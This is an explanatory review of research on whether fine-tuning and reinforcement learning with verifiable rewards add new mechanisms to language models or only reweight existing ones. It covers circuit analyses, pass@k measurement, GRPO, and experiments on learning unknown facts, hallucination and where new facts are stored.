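# Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning build new mechanisms in language models? The evidence against the reweighting view

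## What is the reweighting view, and what would count against it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the network starts with random weights and learns to make these predictions from a huge body of general text. It can then translate, add, write code and recall facts, though unevenly. Later training turns it into an assistant, a programmer or a solver of mathematics problems, and often raises its test scores a great deal. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when its scores rise.

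The reweighting view is the claim that training after pretraining changes how strongly and how often a model uses its existing mechanisms, and does not build new ones. A mechanism here is the internal computation, made of components and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. The comparison is always with a base model, which is the model before the training step under study. The base model is usually freshly pretrained, but sometimes it has already had a round of instruction training.

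### The training steps in question

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, targeted data set, often with weight updates ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses questions paired with answers, and each update raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the given answer.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. In GPT-3, W is a square matrix with 12,288 rows and about 151 million entries. If B has two columns and A has two rows, they have 49,152 entries between them, and Hu and colleagues found that even one or two columns and rows could be enough. Adding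 BA into W after training leaves the network the same shape as before.

Distillation trains a model (the student) on answers written by a stronger model. It often works the same way as SFT, but it matters here because the answers can use methods that the student would rarely or never have produced on its own.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on answers it samples itself, not on supplied answer text. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known result of a mathematics problem or by running tests on code, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely.

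The most common RLVR algorithm in the studies below is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with a learned reward model, whereas RLVR uses a checking program. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets the score (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. If one answer in eight is right, it scores about +2.65 and each wrong one scores about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

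### Where the view came from

Much of the evidence for the reweighting view comes from looking inside transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's main components, stacked in layers, are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a subgraph of this network that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes are heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the information passed between them. If fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, the circuit for a task should differ afterwards.

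The best-known case for the view comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024). The models read a description of seven objects in seven boxes and then had to say what one box contained. Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. The base model, Llama-7B, reached 66%, and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes. One version was fine-tuned with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights.

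Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B. They ran the model on a problem, replaced the signal along a single connection with the signal from a scrambled version of the problem, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The connections whose replacement lowered it most went into the circuit. This gave 72 attention heads in four groups, and with every other head's output set to its average, the model still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic-tuned models, close to nine tenths of the full models' scores, while random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The groups also had the same functions in the tuned models: some heads work out the position of the object in the queried box, others pass that position along, and others fetch the object at that position. When the researchers copied the output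 of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, the base model's score rose to that of the fine-tuned model.

That is good evidence that the old mechanism survives and improves, but it leaves a gap of nine or ten percentage points. A separate search in each fine-tuned model found a circuit of 175 heads, which included only 54 of the original 72, counting each head within its group. Since 18 heads dropped out and more than 100 came in, the summary that fine-tuning keeps the old circuit and adds a few heads understates the change here.

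It is less clear how strongly this counts against the view, because path patching gives no natural cut-off for how many heads to include. Prakash and colleagues started from 90 candidate heads in the base model and 200 in each tuned one. They also ran the 175-head circuit of the LoRA-tuned model inside untouched Llama-7B, where it scored 77%, well above the full base model. They suspect that silencing the remaining heads removed some that push towards wrong answers. But running the 72-head circuit also silences nearly all of those heads, and it scores only 66%, so many of the "added" heads were probably useful for the task before any fine-tuning.

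Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested much longer training on the task itself. They trained GPT-2-small, which has 144 attention heads, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" should continue with "Rebecca". The gap between the scores of the right and wrong names grew from 3.55 to 26.83 over 100 passes through the data. Heads that copied the right name came to copy it more strongly, and heads that joined the circuit duplicated the work of other heads. After the 100 passes, the original circuit, run inside the tuned model, produced a gap within 0.41 points of the full new circuit's 26.65. Chhabra and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had introduced no new mechanism.

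Some heads changed role, however, which complicates a simple reading of the results. In the original model, head 10 of layer 10 was a backup, which copies names mainly when researchers disable the usual copying heads. After three passes, it was copying names routinely, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. This could be described as a new part of the circuit or as an old ability switched on, and the measurements fit both descriptions.

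Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions with different tools in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs, then fine-tuned them to count another letter. When a shortcut worked (the second count was always the first plus one), the model tended to learn a thin "wrapper" over the old ability. If the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old behaviour. They limit their claim to cases where the model had already learned a relevant ability in pretraining.

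*DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Majority voting over several answers improved, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples did not. The developers interpreted this as evidence that training had made correct answers the model could already give more likely, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They suggested this might be because they had trained only on questions from the earlier instruction-tuning stage, with plain sampling. Larger studies in 2025 made the same argument using many more samples per problem.

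*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the circuit studies share a weakness, which is that their models could already do the tasks. GPT-2 gets about 98% on indirect object identification without fine-tuning. Llama-7B gets only 66% on the boxes task, but that is nearly five times the chance rate, and the fine-tuning data were about something else. Fine-tuning is unlikely to build a new mechanism where one already works, so these studies were unlikely to find one. Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks on which the base models did badly, and reported that the edges of the circuit changed more than its nodes.

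### Three senses of "new"

In one literal sense, fine-tuning never adds anything to a model. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads both before and after fine-tuning, and LoRA's extra matrices can be merged into the existing weights. If the reweighting view claimed only this, no experiment could count against it. The view is testable only if a "new" mechanism is something an experiment could find, and "new" has at least three meanings in this literature.

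New content is a fact the model lacked, such as the answer to a question it never got right in a fixed number of tries before training. New structure is a component or connection that performs a function it didn't perform before training. New reach is a problem that the trained model solves but the base model does not, even in many samples.

Only new structure directly contradicts the reweighting view. It is also the hardest to establish, because someone has to find the circuit in both models. The result depends on the threshold for deciding which heads matter and on how one describes what they do. For example, a head that starts copying names when other heads already did so is a new component using an existing method.

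Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model the birthplace of someone it had never read about. The content is new, but the model may look it up with the same heads and layers it uses for every other birthplace. Conversely, heads joined the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects even though the model already answered nearly every case correctly, so the structure changed but the model could do little more than before.

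The case that causes the most confusion is when training lets a model solve new problems without building new mechanisms. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, all of which the base model knows how to do, and the model picks the right step 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all ten about six times in a million, so a few hundred samples are unlikely to include a success. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. This looks like a new ability, but the model may only be performing the old steps more reliably, as the reweighting view predicts. The same result would refute a stronger claim that is sometimes confused with the reweighting view, that reinforcement learning never lets a model do anything that practical sampling couldn't get from its base model.

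### What "the model cannot do it" means

Claims about reach rest on a measure called pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Drawing exactly k answers and checking for a success gives a noisy result. They drew a larger number n for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

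pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, and pass@3 comes to 53%.

A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate, here 0.2, and gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or 49%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that their own formula requires the n samples to be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and that n should be reasonably large relative to k.

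If we know the true probability p that a single answer is right, we can calculate pass@k exactly as 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that a model solves with probability 0.01, pass@1 is 1%. Giving the same model 256 attempts raises the figure to 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per sample | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
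| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Real models' success rates on different problems fall all along this scale. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. On their full test set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Saying that a model cannot solve a problem always means that it did not solve it in the number of samples taken. A run of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. After 256 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit is about 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is about 0.3%. If a base model solves each of a hundred problems 1% of the time, about eight of them would show no success in 256 tries, and a careless reader would conclude that the model cannot solve them. The sampling settings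 also matter. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Letting k grow without limit does not help either. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k to map what a model can reach. They note that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution, so every model would count as able to solve every problem. A claim that training extended a model's reach therefore needs to state the number of samples, and the claim is stronger when that number is larger and the trained model succeeds more often.

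The same arithmetic applies during training, because GRPO learns only from groups in which the answers differ in reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If a checker gives each answer 1 or 0 and the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 47% of such groups would contain at least one success. At the six-in-a-million rate of the ten-step example, only about one group in 2,600 would.

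## Why does fine-tuning learn new facts slowly, and which side does that help?

The simplest way to look for something new in a fine-tuned model is to test it on facts. A model can't work out where an obscure singer was born by reasoning alone. If it gives the right birthplace after training and could not do so before, the training has probably added something.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it did not, and it fitted the new facts much more slowly. They took this as support for the idea that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and learn in fine-tuning to use them more efficiently, which is close to the reweighting view. But the model did eventually fit all the new facts, which counts against that view because training cannot strengthen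 a fact the model doesn't have. Both sides can therefore cite this experiment, and the slowness is weak evidence for either.

### How to tell what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model that was the middle one of five sizes, and questions from EntityQuestions, a data set that turns Wikidata entries into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". The questions covered twelve relations, including birthplaces, spouses, record labels and capitals. The model had to answer from memory, and an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the recorded one. This rule rejects a few good answers. Of 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases and 4 were more or less specific than the recorded answer.

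The researchers developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to sort the facts by how well the model knew them. They used ten prompts for each question. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen solved questions about the same relation and ended with the question itself. The model gave one greedy answer to each prompt, taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. That makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole data set.

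| Category | Rule | Example | Training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 19,528 |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 13,825 |
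| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 27,673 |

A fact counts as Known if at least one of the 170 answers was right, and Unknown if none were. This test is much like pass@k with k = 170.

The researchers then built training sets with different shares of Unknown facts. Every set had exactly 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations, so a set with more Unknown facts had fewer Known ones. They updated all the model's weights and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). They reached the same conclusions with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

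They also removed from the training sets every person, place or thing that appeared in the test questions. The model could not raise its test score by memorising the tested facts, so the score measures how well it answers from what it learned in pretraining.

### What happened over 50 epochs

On a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, the model soon fitted most of the Known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked at about this time. The peak came after 5 to 10 epochs across the different mixtures, and stopping training there is called early stopping. As training continued, the model fitted more of the Unknown facts and its accuracy on development questions fell. By epoch 50 it answered every training question correctly.

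Models trained on more Unknown facts had lower test accuracy, but this alone does not show that the Unknown facts did harm, because those models also saw fewer useful Known facts. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also trained models on each set with the Unknown facts removed. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets were clearly worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training on Known facts alone did little damage.

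The contrast is sharpest when each training set contains only one category. The table gives percent accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
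| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The bottom right-hand figure is for questions the model had answered correctly under all ten prompts before fine-tuning. After memorising 6,142 unrelated facts, the model got nearly half of these questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues call such errors hallucinations with respect to existing knowledge, and count them the same way whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it but gives another answer.

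They summarised the trade-off with a linear regression, using the results after each epoch from all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted Known share) − 8.3 × (fitted Unknown share)

Each share is the number of fitted facts of that type divided by the size of the whole training set. If the model has fitted all the Known facts and a tenth of the Unknown ones at early stopping on the half-and-half set, the shares are 0.5 and 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1%. Fitting the remaining Unknown facts raises the Unknown share to 0.5 and lowers the prediction by about 3.7 percentage points, to 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%.

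The accuracy of the real model trained on the half-and-half set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a drop of 4.2 points. The equation predicts a drop of about that size, though it puts both accuracies two to three points too low. Across all the runs, it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

This regression cannot separate the effect of fitting Unknown facts from the effect of training longer, because the model fits those facts late. The runs without Unknown facts do separate the two effects, and they suggest that the new facts are responsible. Another test supports this. The researchers replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know", and the model then scored 61.8% on the test questions it attempted, both at early stopping and after 50 epochs, although it attempted fewer than 60% of all the test questions.

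The damage also spread to questions about seven relations that were absent from the training data, where the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it worse at naming the founders of organisations.

### The same pattern in open models

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, which outsiders cannot download. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and with Llama-3.1-8B. It kept only the two extreme categories of facts, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts.

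Within one or two epochs, the smallest model answered nearly all the Known training questions correctly, along with 93% of a separate set of HighlyKnown questions. It then began to learn the Unknown facts. By the end it had learned about 95% of them, but its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen to 78%, compared with 96% when it was trained without the Unknown facts. The two larger models dropped to about 85% with the Unknown facts and stayed at 95–97% without them. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between new names and similar names the model had already stored.

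*From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025), an independent study, followed the same protocol with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found a larger gap that appeared earlier. On EntityQuestions, Llama trained on Known facts scored 40.3% at early stopping and 38.5% at the end of training, while Llama trained on Unknown facts scored 28.3% and 24.8%. The gap at early stopping was already 12 points, whereas PaLM 2-S trained on Unknown facts was only three to six points behind the models trained on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts. Early stopping may therefore protect some models less than the original study suggests.

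The clearest measurements of learning speed come from *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026), which used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, the model answered 50 times for each term. Terms it got right at least once took 2.9 epochs on average to learn, and terms it never got right took 11.4. By epoch 20, it had learned 98.4% of the first group, but also 69.7% of the second.

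All these experiments used short factual answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts with Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. They rewrote the training answers to keep only claims the base model could consistently recall, and the fine-tuned models then made fewer factual errors. This supports the finding about damage but gives little evidence about how fast a model learns.

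### What the slowness is evidence of

Gekhman and colleagues argue that because the model fits Unknown facts so slowly, it learns mostly from the Known ones, and that it learns from them how to bring out knowledge it already has. There is good evidence for this, but most of it doesn't depend on how fast the model learns.

The model trained only on Unknown facts had fitted few of its training answers at early stopping, yet it scored 37.5% on the test, three points below the model trained on HighlyKnown facts. The test questions were about other things, so this score cannot have come from facts in the training data. In those first epochs the model must have learned mainly how to answer a bare question with a short answer, and its answers to the test questions came from pretraining.

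Training on some facts also makes other facts easier to retrieve. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions right, against 60.1% for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, saw a similar effect on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on MaybeKnown facts only, then reran SliCK on all the facts. Of the WeaklyKnown facts, none of which were in the training data, 31% had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown in Qwen2 and 43% in LLaMA3. For Unknown facts the shares were 3% and 8%. Some facts change category by chance when the same model is tested twice, but Li and colleagues retested the untuned model and attribute a significant portion of the changes to fine-tuning. The reweighting view predicts that training will help most with untrained facts the model could already sometimes retrieve,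 as happened here.

The damage also partly fits this reading. Gong and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a few solved examples with short chains of reasoning before each question. At the end of training, these examples raised Llama's score from 24.8% to 39.0% if it had trained on Unknown facts, and from 38.5% to 42.2% if it had trained on Known ones, which narrowed the gap from 13.7 points to 3.3. Much of the missing knowledge was evidently still in the weights but had become harder for the model to retrieve. These results may slightly overstate the recovery, because the researchers reported the set of examples that worked best for the model trained on Unknown facts. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, adding examples to the prompt widened the gap.

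The difference in speed is a weaker argument, because part of it follows from how SliCK defines its categories. A training fact counts as fitted when the model's greedy answer is correct. For HighlyKnown facts, the greedy answer was already correct under all ten prompts, so the model only had to learn to give the same answer when the question came without examples. For an Unknown fact, the correct answer may start out thousands of times less probable than the model's top answer, and training has to make it the most probable. Gradual training would take longer to do that even if it were an excellent way to store new facts.

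The results of Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fit this explanation. The model learned a term in about 1.0 epoch when at least a tenth of its 50 sampled answers had been correct, in 3.4 epochs when some but fewer than a tenth had been correct, and in 11.4 epochs when none had. Because the time rises steadily as starting accuracy falls, we need not suppose that the model uses one process to strengthen old facts and a different, less capable one to add new facts.

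This evidence lacks a comparison with pretraining. A fact that appears once per epoch for 50 epochs gets 50 presentations, always in the same words. Pretraining also stores frequently repeated facts much better than rare ones, so it too may need many presentations before the model learns a fact. Showing that fine-tuning is especially bad at adding facts would require teaching the same facts in both stages and counting the presentations each needed. Gekhman and colleagues did not attempt this, and they explicitly use "struggle" to mean slow convergence.

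### Facts that only look unknown

The case against the reweighting view is that the model had fitted every Unknown fact by the end of training. If the model lacked those facts beforehand, training must have added them. A defender of the view can reply that "Unknown" only means that none of 170 answers was correct, and that the model may have already stored many of these facts weakly.

This reply is more plausible than the number 170 makes it seem, because SliCK samples answers at a temperature of 0.5. That squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes unlikely answers much rarer. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 1%, and the most likely wrong answer has 50%. Squaring turns odds of 1 to 50 into odds of 1 to 2,500. The 160 sampled answers would then include the right one at most about 6% of the time, compared with about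 80% if they were sampled from the unadjusted probabilities.

Models can also hold facts that they practically never produce. *Inside-Out* (2025), another study led by Gekhman, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. A model can therefore store some information about an answer that it repeatedly fails to produce. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, though, so the model did not necessarily know these facts in the ordinary sense.

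Li and colleagues found more direct signs of this. After training on MaybeKnown facts alone, Qwen2 could sometimes or always answer 2,459 of 71,855 previously Unknown questions, and LLaMA3 could answer 5,561 of 67,324. They suggest that the models inferred these facts from others they knew. Weak storage would also explain the result, and chance would explain it for some of the questions.

Still, these effects are too small to account for the learning. Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels by testing the model on Unknown facts it had never trained on. After fine-tuning on any one of the categories, it answered at most 3.2% of them correctly. If the model had already stored many of these facts but couldn't easily recall them, fine-tuning should have brought out more of them, as it did with the WeaklyKnown facts in the work of Li and colleagues. This check would miss a fact stored too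 weakly for training on other facts to bring out, but the low score makes it unlikely that most Unknown facts were already familiar to the model.

Studies also use different tests for whether a model knows a fact, so their "unknown" facts aren't strictly comparable. Gong and colleagues treat a fact as known if the model answers correctly under at least one prompt with examples. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) merges SliCK's middle two categories, leaving three. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used fewer samples than SliCK but drew them at a temperature of 1, which is better at finding unlikely answers.

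Their medical identifiers are hard to explain as weak memories. The ontology contains 18,961 concepts, so even a model that always guessed a valid identifier would be right only about once in 19,000 tries. But the model may have seen many of the codes in pretraining. Invented facts remove that possibility, so they are the best test of whether fine-tuning can add content. Gekhman and colleagues considered using them but worried that invented facts might behave differently from real ones.

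In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 made-up pairs of countries and capitals, written as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". When they gave the model the start of such a sentence, it supplied the right capital 99.5% of the time. The model cannot have learned these invented capitals in pretraining, so at least in this case fine-tuning added new content.

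### Fitting an answer and knowing a fact

It is less clear that the model *knew* the new capitals. Jang and colleagues also asked for them as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which did not appear in training. The model's accuracy was 0.0%, and training four times as long did not help. A model trained in the same way on several kinds of fact had tied each answer to the last few words before it, so its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 81.4% when they changed the end of a list request from a colon to "is".

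In the experiment with PaLM 2-S, the 100% accuracy at epoch 50 was measured on the training questions in their original wording. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the model could give the same facts in answer to a reworded question or use them in a longer argument. This is a problem for anyone who counts fitted training examples as learned facts. Researchers who rely on the slow learning of Unknown facts and those who rely on their eventual learning both use this narrow measure.

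A fact that the model can produce in only one wording may still be available for wider use. Jang and colleagues took the model's internal state from just before the answer in an ordinary statement and inserted it at the same point in a list request. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%, so the model had stored the capitals but had not retrieved them when given the list wording.

Training can fix this without teaching the facts again. In the main experiment, Jang and colleagues first trained a second copy of the model on 1,000 different invented capitals, presented in five forms that included questions, dialogues and commands. They then trained both copies identically on the new capitals, using only plain statements. The second copy retrieved 97.7% of the new capitals through the list form, which it had not seen in either stage. It retrieved far fewer through forms that shared no pair of adjacent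 tokens with anything in the first stage, reaching 16.5% with "X's capital is".

The order can also be reversed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first had a model memorise 100 facts for each of five relations by rote, then trained it on some of those facts with ordinary prompts and tested it on all 100 with prompts it had not seen. With ten training prompts, accuracy reached 95%. Rote memorisation had left the facts in a form that later training could make usable.

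These results weaken the objection that fitted facts are mere strings of words. They also separate learning a fact from learning a way to retrieve it, which fine-tuning usually teaches together. When Jang and colleagues replaced the answers in the earlier practice with wrong capitals, the model still retrieved an average of 68% of the new capitals through the list form and a similar form ending in a colon. After practice with currencies, it retrieved 94%. The model must have learned something about answering requests that did not depend on the facts it practised with. Accuracy scores cannot show whether fine-tuning built this way of retrieving facts or revived one from pretraining.

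## Is a newly learned fact a new mechanism, or a new entry in an old one?

To say where someone was born, a model needs a stored link between that person and a place, and lookup machinery that finds the link when asked. Each link holds one fact, but the same machinery can serve thousands of them. If training adds only a new link that the old machinery can find, the model has gained new content without new structure.

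Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier research on how models recall facts. Suppose a model must complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of". Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP layers then work like a table of keys and values, in which the combined name is the key and the values are facts about that person. Attention in the final layer selects the fact needed, here the birthplace, and moves it to the position where the model predicts the next token. If this account is right, learning a new fact might require changes only in the MLP layers.

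### The lookup machinery forms before the facts

Zucchet and colleagues observed this machinery forming in a small transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. They trained it on invented biographies, which gave each person six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. The model first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Its score then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, before it began to learn which attributes belonged to which person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

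To find out what was changing during the flat stretch, the researchers saved the model's attention patterns at different points in training. These patterns set how much each position draws on each earlier one. The researchers then trained new models from scratch with the saved patterns imposed. A new model given patterns from after the flat stretch skipped it and learned individual facts straight away. The original model had evidently been building a way to find facts while its score was flat.

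After pretraining a model on 64,000 people, the researchers fine-tuned it on new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, yet its attention patterns barely changed. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to match keys with values, showed the same collapse. The damage was therefore probably in the table in the MLP layers, while the machinery for reading it stayed in place. Fine-tuning on people the model half knew from pretraining did no such damage and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

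*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) finds a similar division of labour through mathematical analysis, with attention learning to suppress irrelevant context and the MLP storing the associations. Neither result settles what happens in a large model. Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it moves from them, and a model trained only on biographies is under little pressure to develop more than one way of retrieving facts.

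### Where fine-tuning writes new facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, but trained only certain weights and froze the rest. The table gives percent accuracy at the end of training. The last column covers HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data, so it measures how much of its earlier knowledge the model kept.

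| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts | Known training facts | Other HighlyKnown facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| MLP, output ("down") matrices only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| MLP, input ("gate" and "up") matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All MLP weights | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

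When only attention could change, the model learned the task of answering short questions but almost none of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues recommend this as a way to adapt a model when the facts in the training data don't matter. (In one appendix they write that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, but their own results, in the first row of the table, contradict this.)

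The fourth row is more informative about the reweighting view. There the attention heads stayed as pretraining had left them, and the model still learned 94% of the Unknown facts, as many as when every weight could change. The model can therefore retrieve new facts without changes to its attention heads, at least in the wording used for training. The new links must have gone into the MLP layers, since only those could change.

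The attention layers were probably large enough to hold the facts. Going by the model's dimensions, they contain about 154 million weights. LoRA with a rank of 16, applied throughout the network, trains only about 18 million, and it learned about 95% of the Unknown facts. A higher learning rate or longer training might still get more facts into attention. The weak results for each half of the MLP suggest that a new entry requires changing both which neurons respond to a name and what those neurons write, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

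Freezing weights shows what is enough to learn a fact, but a model may learn it differently when all its weights can change. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 invented film facts, such as which real actors star together in a made-up film. They then ran each original model, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only at chosen positions in the text. Swapping them in at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none.

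Nief and colleagues also used a second model, fine-tuned on facts of the same form but not on the tested ones. This model had also learned the attention changes needed at the last step, but the changes in the last MLP layers had to come from training on the tested facts. So ordinary fine-tuning does alter attention in a useful way, but once per type of question rather than once per fact. Grafting shows only that the changed weights matter, so it remains open whether fine-tuning builds a new route to the answer or adjusts an old one.

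### Why similar names interfere

If new facts go into the same table as old ones, learning them should disturb old facts with similar keys. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. Learning a million facts with city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million facts with codes lowered it by only about 4.

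This result is hard to reconcile with two other explanations of forgetting: that new facts displace old ones because the model runs out of room, and that training on unfamiliar facts teaches the model to guess. If either were right, a million coded places should have done as much harm as a million plausible ones.

Forgetting also rose in steps as the invented names became more similar to those of real cities. The researchers varied the similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of code, then trained on 10,000 facts of each type. They measured similarity by comparing the untuned model's representations of the invented names with its representations of real cities.

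| Type of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

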